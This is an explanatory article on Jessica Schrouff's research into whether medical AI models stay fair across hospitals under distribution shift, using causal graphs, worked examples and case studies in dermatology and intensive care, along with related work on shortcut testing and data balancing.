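# Jessica Schrouff on fairness, robustness and reliable deployment of AI models: the causal framing

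## What does Schrouff claim about fairness and robustness?

Jessica Schrouff is a machine-learning researcher who works on the fairness and reliability of AI models, mostly models for health care. In *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift*, a short summary from March 2022, Schrouff (2022) asked whether a model that treats patient groups fairly in one hospital can be relied on to do so in another, a question behind much of this work. Developers build a model on what she calls a "snapshot", meaning data from one population, period or place. Because medical data are scarce, they often consider using the finished model in hospitals that serve other patients or use other equipment. She and sixteen co-authors concluded that whether the model stays fair depends on which factors differ between the two hospitals and how those factors influence one another.

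Schrouff trained as an electrical engineer with a focus on neuroscience. According to a King's College London biography for a guest talk, she held postdoctoral posts at University College London and Stanford before joining Google in 2019, and she worked on health care and responsible AI at Google Research and DeepMind. Her slides *Trustworthy AI*, which are undated but cite work from 2025, list her as Director of Responsible AI at the pharmaceutical company GSK.

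From 2020 to 2023 Schrouff also co-organised a yearly workshop on algorithmic fairness at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the call for the 2020 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, Dieng, Schrouff and colleagues described statistical measures of fairness as an important first step that met with immediate challenges. They presented causality as a "model-first approach" to those challenges, in which the researcher starts with a model of what causes what and uses it to frame and solve the fairness question. They described interpretability as an approach that starts from the user, and granted that it can sometimes be more actionable.

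A year later, in *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Robustness*, Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues replaced interpretability with robustness, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour holds up when its inputs or surroundings change. They noted a similarity between the two fields. An individually fair model treats similar people similarly, and a locally robust model gives similar outputs for slightly altered inputs. They again presented causality as a powerful tool for addressing the limitations of statistical definitions of fairness, but noted doubts about whether causal methods can be applied in practice and whether a causal framing suits the study of discrimination. One of their four open questions was how fairness guarantees hold when the data change. The paper on Hospital A and Hospital B appeared two months after that workshop.

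### The fairness measures, on one example

An invented example illustrates the terms used in the argument. A model examines a photograph of a mole and flags it if cancer is likely. Hospital A has 100 patients under 65, of whom 10 have cancer, and 100 patients aged 65 or over, of whom 30 have cancer. In both age groups, the model flags 80% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy moles. Age is the sensitive attribute, meaning the trait across which fairness is judged.

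This model exactly satisfies equalized odds, which requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. It does not satisfy demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. It flags 17 of the younger patients (8 correctly, 9 wrongly) and 31 of the older ones (24 correctly, 7 wrongly), a gap of 14 percentage points. Its accuracy is 89% for the younger patients and 87% for the older ones, so the subgroup gap, which is the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups, is 2 points.

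The measures already disagree at Hospital A. A perfect model would flag 10 younger and 30 older patients, giving it a demographic parity gap of 20 points, worse than the flawed model's. Schrouff uses two groups with disease rates of 0.4 and 0.6 in the slides to show that a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity in such a case. Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice matters again when the model is deployed elsewhere.

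Both definitions are statements about independence. Let f be the model's output, A the attribute and Y the true outcome. Demographic parity means that f is independent of A. Equalized odds means that f is conditionally independent of A given Y, so once you know whether the patient has cancer, the flag gives no further information about the patient's age.

### Marking what changes between hospitals

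Hospital A, whose data the developers used, is the source. Hospital B, where someone tests or uses the model, is the target. Any difference between them in how the data are distributed is a distribution shift. To say which part of the data has shifted, one needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. With X for the photograph, the mole example has three arrows. Age affects the risk of cancer (A→Y), cancer changes how the mole looks (Y→X), and age changes how skin looks in general (A→X). The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable, each conditioned on its direct causes:

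P(A, Y, X) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | A, Y)

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) add a node S to such a graph, following a framework by Joris Mooij and colleagues. S stands for the environment, with S = 0 for the source and S = 1 for the target. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's factor may differ between the hospitals, and if there is no arrow, the factor is the same in both.

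An arrow S→A marks what Schrouff and colleagues call a demographic shift, a change in patient mix such as an older population. S→Y marks a label shift, where the outcome changes among otherwise comparable patients because the disease is more common or doctors assign the label differently. S→X marks a covariate shift, a change in the images or measurements, such as a new camera or a different angle. The conditioning in each factor distinguishes these shifts. For example, a hospital with older patients will see more skin cancer overall even if the risk at every age is the same as elsewhere, which is a demographic shift without a label shift.

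Hospital B differs from Hospital A in one respect in each of three cases. In the first, it has 50 younger and 150 older patients. In the second, 60% of the older patients have cancer, up from 30%. In the third, its camera loses detail on older skin, so the model flags 50% of the cancers in older patients, down from 80%. The last row of the table combines all three changes. The equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, as in the paper, and the table's figures are in percentage points.

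| Setting | Subgroup gap (accuracy) | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (source) | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Hospital B, older patient mix (S→A) | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Hospital B, more cancer in older patients (S→Y) | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Hospital B, different camera (S→X) | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Hospital B, all three changes | 23 | 17 | 15 |

A change in the patient mix doesn't affect the fairness measures, because each is computed within groups and doesn't depend on their size. In practice, this holds only if the recorded attribute is fine enough. If Hospital B's over-65s are mostly over 80, the age band hides a difference that matters. More disease among older patients leaves equalized odds intact but more than doubles the demographic parity gap. The camera does more harm, because the model now misses half of the older patients' cancers. Since it flags fewer older patients,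 the demographic parity gap shrinks from 14 points to 5, and a hospital that tracked only that gap would conclude that the model had become fairer.

Schrouff and colleagues call it a compound shift when several arrows leave S at once. In the table, the separate changes raise the subgroup gap by 0, 3 and 9 points, but together they raise it by 21 rather than 12, because the faulty images now affect twice as many cancer cases. Compound shifts often come from a single unobserved cause. The paper's example is a new device that produces different images and may also reach some demographic groups more than others. If those groups are healthier or sicker, introducing the device changes A, Y and X together.

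### When fairness transfers

Fairness transfer means that a fairness property measured on the source also holds on the target. The table suggests that transfer depends on the combination of fairness measure and shift. Schrouff and colleagues give the general rule, which they take from earlier work by Harvineet Singh and colleagues. V denotes the model's input variables.

- The demographic parity gap stays the same if V is independent of S given A.
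- The equalized odds gap stays the same if V is independent of S given Y and A.
- The error rate at any given input stays the same if Y is independent of S given V.

The first condition works because the model's output is a function of V. If the inputs from older patients have the same distribution in both hospitals, the average output for older patients is the same in both. The same holds for younger patients, so the difference between the two averages is also the same. The equalized odds condition applies this reasoning within each combination of group and outcome, such as older patients with cancer and older patients without. The condition on error instead concerns the outcome given the input. It fails in the second Hospital B, where the same photograph of a mole on an older patient is more likely to show a cancer because cancer is more common there.

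The graph shows these independences, and the direction of its arrows matters as much as their number. In the mole example, the model predicts a cause, the disease, from its effect, the image, which researchers call an anti-causal task. An arrow S→Y then preserves equalized odds but breaks demographic parity. The same arrow has the opposite effect if the model instead predicts a long hospital stay from blood tests taken on admission, where what the tests measure influences the outcome (X→Y). If Hospital B discharges its patients sooner, the blood tests within each age group are unchanged, so the model flags the same share of patients and the demographic parity gap carries over. But the patients who still stay long in Hospital B are sicker than those in Hospital A. The true positive rate therefore changes, possibly more for one age group than for another, and equalized odds is no longer guaranteed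 to carry over. A team that knows only that the outcome rate differs cannot tell which of its fairness scores to distrust unless it also knows the direction of the arrow between X and Y.

### The claim and how firmly Schrouff holds it

Schrouff claims that fairness and robustness interact, so testing one without the other can mislead. She also claims that the causal structure of the task and of the distribution shift determines whether fairness transfers to a new setting. A fairness score from development data therefore does not guarantee that the model will be fair in deployment.

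Schrouff's broadest claim is that fairness and robustness interact, and she has argued for it outside her technical papers too. In the abstract of her King's College London talk, given while she was at Google Research, she complains that researchers often study robustness, fairness and interpretability in isolation, and on engineered or "simple" tasks such as a yes-or-no prediction with one two-valued attribute. She argues that such settings do not represent real applications in health care. The later slides list concrete links between the fields: fairness is relevant to robustness to demographic shift, and methods developed for robustness can reduce unfairness.

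Schrouff and colleagues credit Singh and colleagues, and Adarsh Subbaswamy and colleagues, with having already used causal structure to guarantee fairness under specified shifts. They add a way to test which arrows leave S in a real pair of datasets. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the gap stays the same when they hold and may still stay the same by accident when they fail. The last row of the table nearly shows such an accident, with a demographic parity gap of 17 points, close to the original 14, in a hospital where the model misses half of the older patients' cancers.

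The warning about development scores needs the least evidence, because a single real failure is enough to show, without a causal graph, that a good score on the source data does not guarantee a good one on the target data. In the paper's dermatology study, the accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point on the American source data to almost 13 on cases from Colombia. Concluding that fairness will transfer requires much more, since it depends on having the right graph and enough data to justify the arrows left out of it.

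Schrouff's own caveats are roughly similar. The paper describes the value of its graphs as "purely illustrative" and warns against medical use without validation. It also notes that some useful techniques, such as manually designing input features for health records, do not fit easily into the causal framework. The slides present causal fairness as one of three families of definitions, alongside the statistical measures above and individual fairness, and list "causal lens" as one of six research directions.

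Two uses of causality are easy to confuse here. Causal definitions of fairness rest on interventions or counterfactuals, such as whether a decision would have been different had the person's attribute been different. Schrouff cautions that this is not the same as replacing the attribute in the record. The work on Hospital A and Hospital B keeps the ordinary statistical measures and uses a causal graph only to describe what has changed between the two hospitals. Much of the doubt recorded at the workshops concerns the first use. Dieng, Rateike and colleagues (2023), including Schrouff, wrote in their report on the 2022 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy (AFCP) 2022*, that causal approaches to fairness "rely heavily on assumptions" about how the data arise. They also asked what causality can add to work on fairness, since nobody can intervene on an immutable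 trait. The second use avoids only some of these problems, because the attribute A is still in the graph as a cause of Y and X, and somebody has to decide where its arrows go. They advise checking with the stakeholders in each setting whether the graph is plausible, though workshop participants also discussed what to do when stakeholders disagree about it.

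## Why can a model be fair in one hospital and unfair in another?

A trained model applies the same formula in every hospital, but its fairness scores are averages over patients, so they can change when the patients or their data change. Schrouff and colleagues use three conditions for when a model's properties transfer between hospitals. The error at a given input transfers if the outcome is independent of the hospital given the model's inputs (Y ⊥ S | V). The demographic parity gap transfers if the inputs are independent of the hospital within each demographic group (V ⊥ S | A). The equalized odds gap transfers if the inputs are independent of the hospital among patients with the same outcome and demographic group (V ⊥ S | Y, A).

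The condition on error keeps the error the same for each kind of patient, but overall accuracy still falls if the target hospital has more of the patients for whom the model is less accurate. None of the conditions alone guarantees that the accuracy gap between subgroups, the main measure in both of the paper's case studies, will stay the same. That guarantee requires the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group to be the same at both hospitals, so only the proportions of the groups can differ.

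### When only disease rates change

In an invented example, a model catches 90% of the cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both patient groups, A and B. At the source hospital, 20% of each group has the disease. At the target hospital, the rate is still 20% in group A but 40% in group B, and nothing else has changed.

| | Source, both groups | Target, group A | Target, group B |
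|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Patients flagged | 26 | 26 | 42 |
| Flagged patients who are ill (precision) | 69 | 69 | 86 |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | 3 | 3 | 7 |

At the target hospital, 400 of 1,000 patients in group B are ill. The model flags 360 of them and 60 of the 600 healthy patients, for a total of 420 flags. Equalized odds still holds exactly, but the demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 16 percentage points. False alarms now make up a larger share of flags in group A than in group B, and patients the model doesn't flag are more likely to be ill in group B.

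Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds always carries over when the disease rate π changes within groups but P(X | Y, A), the distribution of the inputs given outcome and group, does not. The share of patients flagged in a group is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This share is linear in π, with slope TPR − FPR. In the example the slope is 0.8, so a rise of 20 percentage points in the disease rate adds 16 percentage points to the share flagged. Precision is nonlinear in π, and a small change in π can change it a lot.

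They also prove that a useful model cannot in general satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift. The exception is when the changes in the two groups' disease rates offset each other exactly, which in the example would require both rates to rise by the same number of points.

Because the error rates carry over, a hospital can forecast its demographic parity gap without waiting for diagnoses. It needs the error rates from the source and an estimate of each group's disease rate, which Asiaee and Aryan obtain from unlabelled target data. They then choose a separate decision threshold for each group to restore demographic parity. On synthetic data this cut the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but it raised the equalized odds gap, which the shift alone would have left unchanged, from 0.029 to about 0.15.

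This argument assumes that P(X | Y, A) stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan built that assumption into their synthetic data and into a census dataset that they resampled to change the outcome rates. Their experiments therefore confirm the algebra but cannot show how often real shifts take this form. The assumption can fail, for example, when a hospital starts screening and records not only more disease but also milder disease, which looks different in the data.

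The same distinction matters between groups within a single hospital. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes label shift across subgroups, where a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in all, from "presentation shift", where it is equally common but looks different across groups. A model given only the image has equal error rates across groups under label shift, but may have unequal ones under presentation shift, even on data from the same source as its training data.

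### Testing what has changed

The conditions depend on which arrows are absent from the causal graph, so a team needs to find out which arrows leave S. Schrouff and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. It needs data from both settings, though the target sample can be small.

1. Draw a causal graph of the task, without S.
2. Pick a variable and list its causal parents, the variables with arrows into it. In the mole example, the label's only parent is age.
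3. Reweight the patients so that the parents have the same distribution in both settings. A variable without parents needs no weights.
4. Compare the variable's weighted average between the settings, and repeat the comparison on random resamples of the data to get a p-value.
5. If the difference is statistically significant, draw an arrow from S to that variable. Then move on to the next one.

The weighting helps separate a hospital's direct effect on cancer rates from a difference due to its patients' ages. Suppose that Hospital A has equal numbers of younger and older patients, while three quarters of Hospital B's patients are older. At both hospitals, 10% of younger patients and 30% of older patients have cancer. The raw cancer rates are therefore 20% at Hospital A and 25% at Hospital B. If each younger patient at Hospital B counts three times as much as each older one, both rates are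 20%, and there is no reason to draw the arrow S→Y. If 60% of Hospital B's older patients had cancer instead, its weighted rate would be 35%, still higher than Hospital A's 20%.

Nobody knows the right weights in advance with real data, so Schrouff and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to predict which setting a patient came from, using only the parents in the causal graph. Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so they first train a model to predict the diagnosis from the image and then compare its outputs. The test will miss any difference that doesn't affect those outputs.

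They checked the procedure on data where they knew the answer. When they compared the source data with itself, between 2% and 8.5% of the tests on labels gave false positives, against an expected 5%. They also removed some acne cases so that the remaining acne patients were about ten years older. The test detected the changes in age and in the labels, and correctly found none in the images.

The test compares averages, so opposite changes in two groups can cancel out and go undetected, which matters particularly for fairness. If 20% of both age groups had cancer at Hospital B, the weighted rate would be 20%, the same as at Hospital A, and the test would find no label shift. Yet the model would flag both groups equally often at Hospital B, whereas at Hospital A it flagged older patients far more often.

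### Skin conditions in the United States and Colombia

The paper's first case study uses a model that takes one to six photographs of a skin problem, plus the patient's age and sex, and classifies the problem as one of 26 common conditions or "other". Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of the model on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service covering 17 sites in two American states, and tested them on 1,843 cases from a similar service in Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

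The second case study, on intensive care, reports plain accuracy for the same age bands. The table gives the averages for both, in percent.

| Age | Skin, US (source) | Skin, Colombia (target) | General intensive care (source) | Cardiac intensive care (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| 65 and over | 87.8 | 69.0 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

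The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the American data, small enough that a developer could reasonably have called the model fair, but 12.86 points in the Colombian data. On a stricter measure that counts only the model's first guess, people over 65 went from the best-served adult group in the United States to the worst-served in Colombia, although the American differences could have been due to chance.

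The gap between the sexes stayed at about 1 point. The gap between skin types also changed little, from 6 to 5.5 points, but the group with the darkest skin had only 53 source cases and 131 target cases, too few to conclude much from.

Schrouff's March 2022 summary gives the age gap in new settings as roughly 16–21% because it describes an earlier version of the study. The 21% comes from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, the main target in that version, where Schrouff and colleagues measured a gap of 21.32 points. The 16% probably comes from Colombia with children included. The model reached 85.3% for the 544 children in the Colombian data, about 16 points above its result for the over-65s. The published gap of 12.86 points covers adults only and is the figure to use.

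The test found that the change of setting from the United States to Colombia directly affected all three parts of the graph. Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. After balancing for age and sex, 3 of the 27 condition categories still differed in frequency. The images also differed, but only on one dimension of their summary, so the evidence for the arrow to the images is rather weak. Because S has arrows to demographics, labels and images, none of the three conditions holds.

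That removes a guarantee but doesn't show which arrow widened the age gap. The best evidence comes from the first version of the paper, where Schrouff and colleagues split the conditions by whether an earlier run of the tests had detected a shift. For the 10 conditions with a detected shift, the gap between groups grew from 1.1 points in the United States to 10.0 in Colombia. For the other 17, it grew from 4.1 to 8.6. The detected shifts seem to account for part of the problem, but the gap doubled even where the tests had found no shift.

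A different mix of diseases cannot be the whole explanation either. Accuracy for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, rose with age in Colombia, against the general trend, but not in the United States.

### General and cardiac intensive care

For the second case study, Schrouff and colleagues used data from a single hospital system: MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions to a Boston medical centre between 2001 and 2012. The source was 17,641 patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target was 10,442 patients from the two cardiac units. The model used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days.

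The table above shows that fairness did not transfer from the general units to the cardiac units. A team tracking only the largest age gap would have missed this, because that gap was about 7 points in both settings. Patients aged 45–64 trailed the youngest group by 5 points in the general units but were slightly ahead of it in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues describe them as under-served at the source and over-served at the target. The reversal was only partial, since the over-65s had the lowest accuracy in both settings. The gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

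This graph has more variables, because medical history and treatments also influence the outcome. The test found direct effects of the unit type on demographics, on 5 of 30 recorded comorbidities (other illnesses a patient already has) and on treatments. The p-value was 0.45 for vital signs and laboratory results and 0.18 for length of stay, so the published paper draws no arrow from S to these variables.

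Those two results do not prove that nothing had changed. In the first version of the paper, the same data and graph gave a significant difference in length of stay, with a p-value of 0.026 under one weighting scheme and below 0.0001 under another. The later analysis used more flexible classifiers to estimate the weights, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that its test of length of stay may have too little statistical power to detect a real difference.

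A classifier could predict which type of unit a patient was in 87% of the time from their age, sex, history and treatments. Few patients in the general units therefore resemble those in the cardiac units, and the comparison depends heavily on the few who do.

### How far to trust the graph

A significant result is evidence for an arrow, but a non-significant one may mean that there is no arrow, that the sample was too small, or that the test used the wrong summary of the data. Correcting for 27 comparisons, as in the dermatology study, makes real differences even harder to detect. Schrouff and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to flag possible problems, not to certify that something is stable. To argue that there is no arrow, a team would need an estimate precise enough to rule out any change large enough to matter.

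The results also depend on the graph drawn in the first step. In the dermatology graph, the disease causes the image, which assumes that the clinicians' label is a good stand-in for the disease. But if the clinicians chose that label by looking at the photographs, one could argue that the arrow should run from image to label. The label test would then have to balance the images as well as age and sex, and its result might change. Someone who knows how the hospital produced its labels has to choose between the graphs, because the data can't show which is right.

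Unrecorded variables also make the causal graph harder to interpret. The Colombian data lack medical history and symptoms, so an apparent direct effect on the labels may pass through one of those. In intensive care, the reason for admission probably drives nearly everything, but the model isn't given it. An arrow from S is therefore best read as "the setting, or something that differs between settings and is missing from the graph". Such an arrow is sufficient reason to withdraw a guarantee, but it doesn't identify what a hospital should fix.

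### Identical training, different models

Failures in deployment can also have an explanation other than distribution shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which Schrouff co-authored, argues that the training process itself is often the cause. A training process is underspecified when it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out source data. Which model a developer gets may depend on something as minor as the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the model's starting weights.

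They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where learning the wrong behaviour improves performance on the source data. One of their examples is a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicts cancer in such data, so any model trained to do well on them should learn to use it, and should then fail on unmarked skin. Relying on a correlation that does not hold elsewhere is called shortcut learning. Under underspecification, a good rule and a shortcut perform equally well on the source data, so identically trained models may fail in different ways or not at all.

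D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only choices, such as the random seed, that didn't affect their score on the ordinary test. They then compared the models on stress tests, for example on separate patient groups or on data from a new source. In 2020 they reported that models with the same ordinary test score performed differently on the stress tests in medical imaging, health records, language and general vision, and some of the differences affected fairness.

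In the 2022 case studies, Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random seeds, which allows a rough check of how much the seed matters. In Colombia, accuracy was 69.0% for the over-65s, with a spread of 2.0 points across the copies, and 81.9% for the youngest adults, with a spread of 1.7. Seeds alone cannot produce such a large and consistent gap, which points to a structural cause. After the team tried to correct the intensive care model for age, the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units varied about five times as much between copies as before, which Schrouff and colleagues thought might be a sign of underspecification.

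Ten seeds are a limited check, however, because all the copies could have picked up the same avoidable shortcut. They shared an architecture and a training set, and the dermatology copies also started from the same pretrained image model. Schrouff and colleagues note that they did not study the effect of architecture or training strategy.

The three conditions connect the two explanations because they concern the data and apply to any function of the inputs. If the equalized odds condition is met, a model's gap is the same at the source and the target whichever seed the developer used, so a team can compare candidate models on source data. If it is not met, two models that are equally fair at the source may differ at the target, and the team needs labelled target data to find out which is better.

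## Can unfairness be removed before a model is deployed?

A developer who finds that a model is unfair can try to correct it before deployment. Schrouff and colleagues tried this with their intensive care model, whose accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points between age groups in the general units. They kept the trained model and adjusted its outputs for each age group until equalized odds held. In the general units, this reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.00001 and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the accuracy gap from 7 points to 11.4 and the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16. When they aimed for demographic parity instead, the gap again almost vanished in the general units but rose slightly in the cardiac units.

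The adjustment suited the pattern of errors at the source, but the pattern at the target was different. For example, a correction in favour of patients aged 45–64 would probably have widened the lead they already had over the youngest group in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues had expected this kind of failure. They could prove that fairness carries over from the source mostly in cases where only the patient mix changes, and these units also differ in their patients' medical histories and treatments.

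Another option is to restrict the model's inputs. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that uses the causal graph to keep only inputs that satisfy the conditions for transfer. In the intensive care graph, the unit type has arrows to medical history and treatments, so both differ between units even among patients of the same age and sex. Laboratory results and vital signs have no arrow from the unit type, but they also differ because they depend on history and treatments. This rules out every clinical input. Age and sex alone fail the condition on error, because patients of the same age and sex have different illnesses in the two kinds of unit. As Schrouff and colleagues point out, the method leaves no usable model here. It also cannot handle a label shift, which they had found in the Colombian skin data, and selecting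 inputs makes little sense for photographs because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

More varied training data did not help in dermatology either. Schrouff and colleagues added cases from the Australian and New Zealand clinics to the American ones and tested the new model in Colombia. The age gap there, based on only the model's first guess, was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the earlier model.

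### Testing for shortcuts

None of these remedies depends on knowing why the model is unfair. One possible cause is shortcut learning. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), with Schrouff as senior author, developed a test for it in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model's use of age is not necessarily a flaw. They therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

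The test compares many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode age, meaning how well one can predict a patient's age from the model's internal features. Each version predicts both disease and age from the same features. During training, Brown and colleagues multiply the learning signal from the age prediction by a chosen factor. Positive factors make the features more informative about age, and negative factors make them less so. They train 125 models, using 25 factors with five random seeds each. To measure age encoding, they freeze each model's features, fit a simple age predictor to them and record its average error in years. To measure unfairness, they estimate how steeply the true and false positive rates change with age. If unfairness rises and falls with age encoding across the versions, they conclude that the training setup produces a shortcut.

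| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 | 0.075 |

A negative correlation for age and a positive one for race both mean that models with more information about the attribute are less fair. The signs differ because the age correlation is between unfairness and the error in predicting age, whereas for race, Brown and colleagues measured how well the features predict race.

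In the original chest X-ray data, patients with effusion (fluid around the lungs) were only about three years older on average than those without, but the test still found a weak shortcut. Brown and colleagues then discarded some cases to widen the difference to 11 years, which made the shortcut much stronger. When they matched the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant.

The same experiment shows why age encoding alone is a poor guide to fairness. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had a disparity of about 1.6% per decade of life, compared with 47% for those trained on biased data.

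For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the test showed that unfairness between Black and White patients depended on how strongly the model encoded race. Some versions of the model were fairer than the original and performed just as well. In the biased effusion data, however, halving the unfairness slightly reduced performance.

Changing the acne model's encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness, although there were good reasons to suspect a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues suggest the unfairness may have other causes, such as a condition looking different in some groups or less reliable labels. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, though, because the correlation of −0.177 is not much smaller in magnitude than the −0.224 that counted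 as a detection for effusion. The test also doesn't measure how much of the unfairness a shortcut causes, and its results can be misleading if the subgroups are small or the versions of the model differ too little in their encoding.

### Balancing the training data

Balancing the effusion data by age gave fairer models at no cost in performance, which makes it an attractive remedy. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when developers can expect such a result. They study joint data balancing, which makes the label Y statistically independent of an attribute Z, such as a patient's age group or the background of a photograph. It replaces the training distribution P with

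Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

The fraction is the weight given to each case. At Hospital A in the mole example, 20% of patients have cancer and half are 65 or over. If age and cancer were unrelated, 10% of all patients would be older people with cancer. The actual share is 15%, so each of these patients gets a weight of 10/15, or about 0.67. Each younger patient with cancer gets a weight of 2. The weighted data contain 20 cancers in each age group, and age alone no longer helps predict cancer.

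Whether this produces a good model depends on the causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. In a wildlife photograph, the animal's shape would be connected only to the label, the snow behind it only to the attribute, and fur colour that varies with habitat to both. They call this last part entangled. Balancing works if two conditions hold in the original data:

- Given the attribute, the background and the entangled part carry no information about the label or the animal's shape.
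- Given the label, the animal's shape carries no information about the attribute.

The ideal model for the balanced data is then optimal and performs equally well however strongly the label and the attribute are associated in the target data. The guarantee covers only changes in that association, not other changes such as a new camera. Anti-causal tasks generally meet both conditions if the link between label and attribute is purely spurious, while most causal tasks violate the second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The model must also learn features that keep the parts separate.

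The table gives results on test data where the label and the attribute were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and attribute.

| Task and training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Digits with entangled colour, balanced | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
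| Reviews, only labels balanced | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Celebrity photos, unbalanced | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Celebrity photos, balanced | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

In the digit task, the model decides whether a handwritten digit is smaller or larger than 5. Schrouff and colleagues replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, whose colour was strongly associated with the answer in the unbalanced data. Balancing the data solved this problem, and they could no longer recover the colour from the model's features.

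In the entangled version, the colour depended on both the label and the attribute, so it still helped predict the label after balancing. A model that predicts from the colour will get at least one combination of label and attribute entirely wrong, which is consistent with the worst-group accuracy of 0.00. A developer who checked only that the label and the attribute were independent in the training data would have missed the problem.

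In the review task, which is causal, the model uses the text of an Amazon review to predict whether readers found it helpful. The attribute is an artificial marker added to common words, so that "the" becomes "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others. Balancing made the model fairer here too, but the task exposed a different problem. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing is not generally equivalent to deleting the unwanted link between label and attribute from the graph, because reweighting can create new associations elsewhere.

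An invented version of the task shows how. Suppose there are two groups of 100 reviews, each with a different marker, and half the reviews in each group are well argued. Readers find 40 reviews in the first group helpful, of which 30 are well argued, and 80 in the second, of which 45 are well argued. Overall, 60% of the reviews are helpful, so balancing reweights each group until 60% of it is helpful. The first group is then 58% well argued, but the second only 44%. Balancing has created a link between the marker and the quality of the argument, which were previously unrelated.

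This matters if the developer also adds a regularizer, a training penalty that here pushes the model's output to be independent of the marker. The model can satisfy the penalty on the original data and still use the quality of the argument, but on the balanced data the penalty discourages it from using that quality. In experiments on real reviews, the regularizer alone made performance steady as the association between label and marker changed. When the data was also balanced, medium strengths of the regularizer made performance less steady, and accuracy was lower overall.

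CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is a more realistic case because nobody planted the correlation. The task is to detect blond hair, and about half of the people not labelled male are blond, compared with about 7% of men. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.84. Starting from a pretrained image model raised it to 0.73. A regularizer on the unbalanced data reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15, presumably because the model missed most blond people of both genders. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that some other attribute also influences the label.

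### Removing demographic information

Developers can also try to remove demographic information from a model's features. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, tested this among other methods, training 3,456 chest X-ray models on one dataset. On X-rays from that dataset, some methods closed a 20-point age gap in missed cases of cardiomegaly with little loss of overall performance. But fairness on that dataset did not reliably predict fairness on X-rays from elsewhere. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for detecting effusion, with fairness measured across age groups, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race. Of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

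Yang and colleagues then looked for a better way to choose a model using only source data. Among models with acceptable performance, they compared choosing the one that was fairest on the source data with choosing the one whose features encoded the least demographic information. The second rule gave smaller fairness gaps outside the source data, on average across 42 settings. Their p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ probably overstates the evidence, because 42 settings alone could not produce a value nearly that small.

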